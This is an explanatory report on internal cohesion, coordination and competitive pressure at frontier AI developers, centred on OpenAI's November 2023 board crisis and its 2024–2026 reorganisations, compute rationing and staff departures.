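# Internal cohesion and coordination in frontier AI companies under competitive pressure

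## Cohesion, coordination and competition in AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by seven people in 2021; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; Meta's superintelligence group; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Thinking Machines Lab, a younger start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, competes with them for staff.

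Frontier AI companies compete for the same researchers and chips and for many of the same customers and investors, and most of them have grown very fast. They have also had a lot of leadership trouble. A board has removed a chief executive and then had to take him back, founders have left to start rivals, and expensive recruits have left within months. Competition may well be to blame for all of this, but some developers have held together under much the same pressure.

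Outsiders learn what happens inside these companies mainly from unnamed staff, witnesses in lawsuits and the companies' own public statements. All of these sources have something to gain from their version of events, so it matters who made a claim and how the company responded.

### What the words mean

Cohesion here means the degree to which members of an organisation, especially its leaders, stay in it and keep supporting its common decisions. A member can do one without the other. For example, a researcher might stay because of her shares while quietly working against a decision.

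Social psychologists have used the word "cohesion" for decades without agreeing on its meaning. Festinger and colleagues defined it as the forces that keep a group together. *Exploring employees' beliefs regarding the potential benefits of virtual worlds*, a paper on software for remote offices, briefly reviews later attempts to improve on that definition. One result was a distinction between task cohesion, where people stay together because they want to get the group's work done, and social cohesion, where they stay together because they value each other's company. An AI lab could easily have strong task cohesion and weak social cohesion, or the reverse.

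Coordination means fitting together the work and decisions of separate people and teams. Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, describe it as managing dependencies among activities. A model release has many such dependencies. The training team needs data from one team and chips from another, and the safety testers need a finished model some weeks before the launch date. If one of these dependencies goes unmanaged, coordination fails, even if everyone means well.

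A faction is a group inside an organisation that acts together, over time, against another group over who makes decisions or what the organisation is for. An argument over one product does not make a faction, and neither does a group of friends who eat lunch together. Harmless informal subgroups like this are common, and *The Role of Cohesion and Productivity Norms in Performance and Social Effectiveness* treats the cohesion of a subgroup separately from the cohesion of the whole work group. At an AI developer, a research team can be very close-knit while the company as a whole is losing cohesion.

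Two invented companies illustrate the difference between cohesion and coordination. The first has research teams in two cities. Everyone likes the chief executive and nobody has resigned in a year, but nobody has decided which team owns the next coding model, so both teams train one and half of the computing power is wasted. At the second, the heads of research and product are each trying to get the other fired. They agree only on a release date and a written list of who delivers what, and the model ships on time. The first company would look healthier than the second if we counted resignations, but less healthy if we counted missed deadlines.

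### Four channels of competitive pressure

AI developers face competitive pressure from scarce computing power, rivals' bids for staff, the race to release models, and shares whose value depends on a stock-market listing.

Competition for staff gets the most press. The developers hire from the same small pool of researchers, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, and some of those researchers receive offers that are hard to refuse. Some also have a reason to hurry, because they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI systems. Researchers told Axios that besides money, they care about access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and the freedom to pursue the technical approach they believe in, all of which a rival can also offer.

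Losing staff interrupts a company's projects and unsettles the colleagues who remain, and the company must then pay to recruit replacements from the same small pool. Hiring those staff may also cause problems for the company that outbids it. A single unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. The concern is plausible, because people won through bidding may care about different things from the people who built the company.

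Competitive pressure also reaches developers through computing power. Training and running large models takes many specialised chips, and a developer that runs short has to buy more at market prices. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, a report on the German financial site finanzen.net, the company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing power that it had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts. That purchase equalled nearly 30% of the quarter's revenue of about $17 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, while finanzen.net gives about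 $901 billion, probably from a later version of the prospectus.

Inside a company, the shortage becomes a problem of compute allocation, or deciding how much computing power each team gets. The same chip can't serve customers, train the next model and run a safety experiment at once, so at least in the short run one team's gain is another's loss. This gives people a recurring reason to take sides, even when they agree on the company's purpose.

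A developer that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that launches first. This race is hard to document, but some evidence comes from Anthropic's S-1, the filing that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but anything beyond that has to apply to the whole industry. He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems. He attributes slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. If he is right about the cause, falling behind for a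 few months costs money. But companies write prospectuses for investors and with lawyers' advice, so the wording is better evidence of what Anthropic wants shareholders to expect than of how its managers argue about a launch.

The last channel is equity. AI developers pay staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees earn these shares or options in instalments by staying at the company, a process called vesting. A tender offer is an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell shares that aren't publicly traded to investors.

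Anthropic's case shows how much money can depend on when staff sell their shares. In 2025 the company offered to buy back shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their holdings, with a limit of $2 million (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). In April 2026 it completed a tender offer for about 180 million shares at roughly $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, 2026). When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its offer price was $83 and its shares started trading at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anyone who sold in April therefore received less than a third of the offer price seven months later.

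Unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The remaining $46 billion or so still depended on conditions such as continued service. Equity also makes it harder for other developers to keep their staff. Axios found that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing. The gains are also very unequal among colleagues. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told VCCircle that early employees who started in very junior roles should do better out of Anthropic's listing than people who joined in very senior ones just before it.

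A public listing weakens the hold that equity has on staff, but only gradually. Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the moment "ill-advised" for going public, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because interest fell short. SpaceX, Musk's space and AI company, had already listed in June, and the parents of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group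 have traded publicly for many years. The developers therefore differ considerably in how long their shares have been publicly traded, if at all, which is useful for comparing them.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organisation disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving, which gives their objections time to work.

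Managers learn from a resignation (exit) that something is wrong, but often very little about what. An objection (voice) can be specific, but the person who makes it has to spend time and effort and may get nowhere. Hirschman generally treated exit as involving no sacrifice unless the person felt loyalty. If leaving is easy and arguing is hard, people leave, and the organisation loses the complaints that might have corrected it. Washington Monthly gives the example of private schools, which drew away from public schools the kind of parents who would otherwise have pushed hardest for reform. It also quotes Hirschman's remark that the people in charge of a "lazy monopoly" may want to keep a limited way out for critics whose complaints would be uncomfortable.

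A researcher with three job offers may be one of the few people whose objection to a risky release would carry weight, and she is also one of the people who can most easily leave. The offers make her less likely to object, since she can leave instead, but they also give her objections more weight, because a manager who knows she could join a rival next week has good reason to listen. Unvested shares make leaving more expensive, which could lead her to argue harder or to keep quiet until the next vesting date. Exit can create a competitor as well as remove a critic, as when former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic.

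Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice. In a follow-up essay that shares the book's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he argued that the effort of using voice can sometimes become a benefit, because people who fight for something they believe in may find the fight worthwhile in itself. An organisation that recruits people through its mission will probably employ more people like that than most organisations do.

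### Three rival claims

There are three competing accounts of what all this pressure does to a company:

- Competition unites a company, because a common rival gives its members a reason to settle their differences.
- Competition breaks a company up, because rivals keep offering its members something better.
- Fast growth does the damage, and competition matters only because it drives the growth.

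Research on conflict between groups gives some support to the claim that competition unites, because such conflict can sharpen a sense of "us versus them". *The effects of local socio-political events on group cohesion* sets out that reasoning, but it studies far-right communities online, which are very different from software companies. If the claim is right, internal quarrels should die down when a rival pulls ahead. If companies lose cohesion because staff get better offers elsewhere, departures should follow those offers and occur mostly among the people who receive them. If growth is the cause, a developer that faces fierce rivals but hires slowly should stay cohesive.

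Growth and competition tend to happen at the same time. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months, over the same period that bidding for researchers became intense. One company's history will therefore rarely be enough to separate the effects of growth from those of competition, and more than one of the claims could be true of the same company at different times.

### Why cohesion matters for safety

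Frontier developers decide when to release a model, whether to pause training after something goes wrong, and how much money and computing power to spend on safety measures. These decisions usually mean giving something up now for a benefit that is uncertain or goes to someone else. The people in the company who lose out have a motive to reopen the question. A divided company may never reach a decision, or may abandon one within months.

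Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. But voting control does not oblige engineers to stay, and a pause at one company achieves less if the people who opposed it resign and continue the same work at a rival.

The opposite worry is that a very cohesive company may silence warnings. Cohesive groups tend to perform better. *The Role of Cohesion and Productivity Norms* cites several meta-analyses that found a positive relationship between cohesion and performance, although its size varied. But a group can do a job well without noticing that the job is a mistake. To notice, a company needs people who will object, and if colleagues treat objection as disloyalty, an engineer who finds a flaw in a safety test may say nothing. Cohesion in the sense used here allows someone to argue against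 a decision, lose, and then help carry it out. Outsiders can't easily tell a company where this happens from one whose critics have already left, though.

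## OpenAI, November 2023: the board removes the chief executive and staff bring him back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later it agreed to take him back, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this crisis because several of the people involved later had to testify about it in a lawsuit.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over three rounds. The non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation. Its job was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans, would benefit humanity. The independent directors held no shares in the company. Formally, a majority of the six directors could fire the chief executive without consulting investors or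 staff.

### The five days

Three of the six directors were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, which gave them four of the six votes. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

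The board announced the next day, a Friday, that it was removing Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no examples. Brockman was to step down as chairman but keep his job. He quit that day instead, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

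Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning of Altman's removal. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff. Nadella later testified that he wanted to stop the two men from starting another company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

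The directors spent the weekend negotiating over Altman's return while also looking for someone to replace Murati. From Sunday evening to Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. At about 2:30 a.m. she told him that things looked "very bad". The directors had explained to her why he couldn't be chief executive, and they wanted somebody new in place that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

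By then staff were signing a letter to the board, threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. They complained that the directors' conduct had damaged the company and its mission. Field reports that more than 750 people signed, roughly 97% of the staff, which newspapers at the time put at about 770. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

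On Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) lists the new board as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer and had some influence over who joined later. Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors, and one of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, became a director in March 2024. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

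### What the directors had against Altman

Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Musk owned a competitor, and Murati was running another by the time she testified. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Sutskever is a somewhat more credible critic than the others because, although he also runs an AI company now, he still held OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion, so evidence that hurt OpenAI could have cost him money.

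In a deposition on 1 October 2025, which a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

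Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he told the lawyers that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting until most board members were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a run of departures eventually created that majority. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year. The deposition is more consistent with a shorter effort, in which he considered the idea for a year but gathered the screenshots after the directors, probably D'Angelo, asked for them.

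Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did the claims that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Sutskever didn't check either claim with the people who would have known. The memo also covered a dispute over whether the model GPT-4 Turbo had to go through an internal safety review, and under questioning he admitted he didn't know whether it had. He suggested several people for the directors to interview but didn't know whether anyone had followed up. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

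Sutskever had seen some of it himself, though. He said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also said that Dario Amodei, before leaving to co-found Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. Murati made a similar criticism at the trial. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying that Altman had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things". When a chief executive leaves a dispute like this open, both sides have a reason to keep fighting, and a quarrel between two people can grow into a conflict between factions.

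The other directors had their own complaints, mostly about what Altman had not told them. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because the board was used to being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). In her video deposition, McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). No single act led to the dismissal, which Toner attributed to a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

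Doubts about Altman among his colleagues went back years. In September 2017, during the founders' negotiations over OpenAI's structure, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they did not trust his judgement in the talks and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation, according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on his testimony. Murati put her own complaints in a list dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was generating "chaos and churn", and that the company tried to do everything at once because the pressure to change priorities never stopped. She also wrote that a leading goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how the company reached it. She asked him to bring his doubts about her area to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others.

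In Hirschman's terms this was voice, and it was specific enough to act on. It also came two months before ChatGPT's release, and the steepest growth and the fiercest bidding for researchers came after that. Neither can have started the trouble between Altman and his senior staff, though both may have made it worse. The revenue target shows that there was already commercial pressure.

Murati stood by the memo at the trial. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. She called her concerns "completely management related". Sutskever's complaint was broader, because he thought Altman's conduct was bad for the creation of safe AGI.

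### The talk of a merger with Anthropic

On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors also discussed handing OpenAI to a competitor. Sutskever testified that Toner told the others on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended quickly.

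Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the merger proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner seemed the keenest. This is one participant's memory from two years later. He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, who had just been asking about family ties between Anthropic and a funder that Toner had once been associated with. OpenAI had an interest in making the old board look close to a competitor. Still, the merger talk does show that the four directors agreed on removing Altman but not on what to do afterwards. They had not been firm allies before, either. In October Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to inappropriate for a director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported her leaving the board.

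### Altman's answer, the outside review and the verdict

Altman denied under oath that the board had fired him for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to The Mendocino Voice. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." OpenAI's lawyers portrayed the lawsuit as Musk's attempt to harm a company he had failed to control.

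The new board commissioned an outside review from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board when the summary was published.

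This partly supports Altman's account, but "a breakdown in trust" also describes what happens when a chief executive misleads his directors, so the phrase doesn't show who was at fault. Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, had no reason to doubt their independence but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

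The trial didn't settle the matter either. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jurors therefore never ruled on whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) lists all three as questions in the case. Even a ruling on them wouldn't have decided whether the board was right to fire Altman, and no court has weighed the sworn testimony about November 2023.

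### Why the board's authority failed

Nobody seriously disputed the directors' power to dismiss Altman. But the directors needed other people to keep the company running the next morning and had asked almost none of them in advance.

If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, consulting widely would have ended the attempt to remove him. But secrecy meant that Microsoft, the executives and the staff learned of the decision at about the same time as the public, with one sentence of explanation. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

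Microsoft mattered most, because it supplied the money and computing power and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella tried and failed to get specifics from the directors, and described the affair as "amateur city". His job offer then let staff threaten to leave together, under the same leaders, for a company that already had rights to the technology. People who quit a company normally scatter to different employers and lose access to their work. In Hirschman's terms, exit became a very strong form of voice, because staff could make a demand and name where they would go if the board refused.

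Murati could perhaps have kept the executives on the board's side, since she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and the board had put her in charge. But Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" and had no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati says the board never gave an adequate justification. The two accounts are compatible, because Murati and the directors each expected the other to make the decision legitimate. In the meantime, staff heard mainly from Altman's side. McCauley testified that the board received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup".

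At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of a non-profit's purpose, because a charity may do more good by closing than by carrying on badly. But it was a very bad thing to say to people whose work and savings were in the company. Sutskever disagreed with her in this case, so by then the majority of four was no longer solid.

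The board might well have succeeded with the same legal powers if it had prepared differently. It could have shown Microsoft some of the evidence on the Friday, published two or three concrete examples, and obtained Murati's public support before naming her interim chief executive. Even that might not have been enough, because Brockman and Pachocki, who left within hours, would probably have left anyway.

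### Why almost everyone signed

There are four common explanations of the staff letter, and each of them probably holds for some of the signers.

Loyalty to Altman is the obvious explanation for the staff's response. Employees posted hearts online in support of his return, and three senior researchers quit on the first day, before there was any letter to sign and when leaving meant a real sacrifice. But the slogan that many staff posted, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was about colleagues rather than Altman. The letter's signers also objected to the board's decision to replace Murati, which suggests they cared about more than Altman.

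Fear of collapse has the best direct evidence. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati said that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Years later, both had reason to describe their reversal as a rescue, but Murati's texts from the time fit her testimony. On the Monday she asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI wouldn't "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Musk. Competitors were ready to hire, so a leadership dispute could empty the company within days, and that pressure influenced the decision as people made it. Each new threat to leave also made a collapse more likely and gave the next person a better reason to sign.

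Staff also had money at stake. Newspapers had reported that autumn that OpenAI was arranging a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put it in doubt. For some employees the sale would have been worth more than years of salary. The prospect of losing it probably influenced staff, but this is difficult to separate from the fear of collapse, because the shares were worth little if the company fell apart. Sutskever denied that he had worried about his own equity that weekend. A better test would be whether people with nothing to sell, such as recent hires, signed less often than the rest. Around 97% of staff signed, which leaves hardly any room for such a difference and suggests that the tender offer alone can't explain the result.

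Peer pressure could explain why the share of staff who signed rose from a large majority to nearly everyone. The campaign was partly public, and a senior executive's name headed the list. Once most of a team had signed, a missing name would have stood out, and if Altman returned, that person would have had to keep working with colleagues who had signed. Signing carried little risk because signatories were only threatening to resign, and nobody ever had to follow through.

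Some staff may well have preferred to stay at OpenAI even under Shear. The letter shows how many people wanted to stop the breakup, or wanted their colleagues to see them trying to stop it, but not how many would have moved to Microsoft.

### The people who left afterwards

When Altman returned, he told staff, "we didn't lose a single employee" (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). This was true in the sense that Pachocki and the two researchers who had quit with him were back. In the same message, Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and hoped to keep working with him, although Sutskever was no longer a director.

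Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he didn't mention the crisis as a reason. Murati left that September. Altman learned of it the same morning, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced his exit too. In a note to staff, Altman called the departures amicable and uncoordinated but said he wouldn't "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt" (Fortune, 2024). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, stayed until the company dissolved her team at the end of 2024, one of several team closures that year. She testified that the new directors had worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

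Murati and Sutskever had both supplied the case against Altman before he became their boss again. Without that history, their two exits over ten months would not mean much, since senior people leave AI companies for many reasons. Murati made the same criticisms of his management in 2026 as in 2022, so his return had evidently not resolved them. Anyone judging OpenAI's cohesion by the letter of November 2023 would have counted both her and Sutskever as contributing to that cohesion.

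## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: growth, rationed computing power and repeated reorganisation

Calvin French-Owen, who had earlier co-founded the data company Segment, joined OpenAI as an engineer in May 2024, when it had a little over 1,000 employees. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he had been there longer than about 70% of them. He left in the summer of 2025 and described the company in *Reflections on OpenAI*, on his site calv.info. He liked OpenAI and left without a quarrel, so he had less reason to attack it than the witnesses in Musk's lawsuit did, but he saw it mainly from the engineering side.

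### What tripling the staff did

According to French-Owen, growth on this scale broke nearly everything, including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and how the company shipped products. Nobody enforced a common coding style, and the team planning a piece of work usually decided how to do it. He found about half a dozen separate software libraries for jobs such as managing queues. The main backend program became "a bit of a dumping ground", and the automatic checks on new code failed more often than one would expect. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff.

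Product teams duplicated each other's work too. OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, before it decided to launch one. When French-Owen first asked for the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one, although there was by the time he wrote. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and other people joined the ones that showed promise. Such duplication is often sensible in research, because nobody knows beforehand which prototype will work and people learn from the failures, but it is harder to defend in the case of the six queue libraries.

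The same loose arrangements let OpenAI move very fast once it had picked a goal. By February 2025 AI coding tools were quickly gaining popularity, and OpenAI's staff felt pressure to release their own. The company merged two teams, a process French-Owen calls slightly chaotic, and about 17 people built Codex in seven weeks. When they needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, they asked its managers and had two the next day. At a company that assigns staff through quarterly planning, the same request could easily have taken months.

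French-Owen also noticed that people's goals varied with how long they had worked at OpenAI. Long-serving staff were more likely to see it as a research lab or non-profit. Many of the newer leaders came from large technology companies. The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024) lists some of that year's recruits, including Sarah Friar, who had run the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, as chief financial officer, and Kevin Weil, formerly of Twitter, as chief product officer.

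French-Owen attributed about 70% of leaders' departures to growth alone, because nearly every leader was doing a very different job from two or three years earlier. His estimate would support the view that growth, rather than competition, weakens cohesion. But it is one engineer's guess, made before the departures of 2026. Several people who left that year, including the chief revenue officer and the head of ethics, had been there for less than a year, which is hardly long enough for their jobs to change in the way he meant.

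### The contest for chips

Computing power costs far more than anything else and is much harder to share between teams than engineers, who are fairly easy to lend for seven weeks. French-Owen wrote that one minor Codex feature cost as much in chips as Segment's entire infrastructure. At some point an executive has to refuse a team's request for computing power.

OpenAI tried to settle one of these claims in advance. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the following four years. The promise was weaker than it sounded, because it had no public schedule and a fifth of the 2023 supply would be a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more chips.

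Fortune (2024) reported that the team didn't receive the computing power it had been counting on. Leike resigned in May 2024, the same month as Sutskever, and publicly complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year period, when it could still have argued that it had time to deliver the computing power. By September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI and former researcher there, had told Fortune that half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months.

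Researchers without a promised share of computing power had to ask top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 after interviewing ten current and former employees. The article also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. According to several people close to the company, researchers who didn't work on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, often got nothing or too little to test their idea. A grant that is too small may be worse than a refusal, because it uses up computing power and leaves the researcher with no result to support the next application. The teams behind Sora, a video generator, and DALL-E, an image generator, felt neglected. One former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

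Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Chen and the critics could both be right if most of that research is about language models, since a researcher with a different approach could still be refused computing power.

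### From a rival's release to a resignation

In late 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. In December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. In January 2026 Jerry Tworek, the vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on "reasoning" models, left after seven years. He said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

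Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders had rejected his requests for more chips and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

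Competition probably made a wrong bet more damaging for OpenAI. A former employee said that the company had "less of a luxury to slow down" because Google and Anthropic had stronger models. If chips had been plentiful, Pachocki might have let Tworek try his idea, even while doubting it. It is less clear that competition caused Tworek to leave. The order of events fits the explanation that Gemini 3 caused the code red, the code red took away his chips, and losing them made him leave. But the refusals had already been going on for months, and two scientists could have had the same argument at a lab with no competitors.

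Sora shows more clearly how a rival's success led to a departure. OpenAI was moving towards coding and business customers to regain ground from Anthropic. In March 2026 it decided to shut the Sora app because it lacked computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. A month later Bill Peebles, who led Sora's research, announced that he was leaving. He wrote warmly about the team in his farewell note, but he also wrote that "Cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026). By entropy he seems to have meant varied and partly unplanned work, the kind that French-Owen had admired a year earlier.

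Two other employees left over what OpenAI was doing, with no reported link to chips. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 after suggesting that the company's economic research was turning into promotion. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that her mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT was "impossible".

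### The reorganisations of 2026

By mid-August 2026 OpenAI had reorganised nearly five times that year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, 龙's article for a Chinese financial news site. The exact number depends on what counts as a reorganisation.

Early in the year OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote the company's founding mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven members elsewhere and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist".

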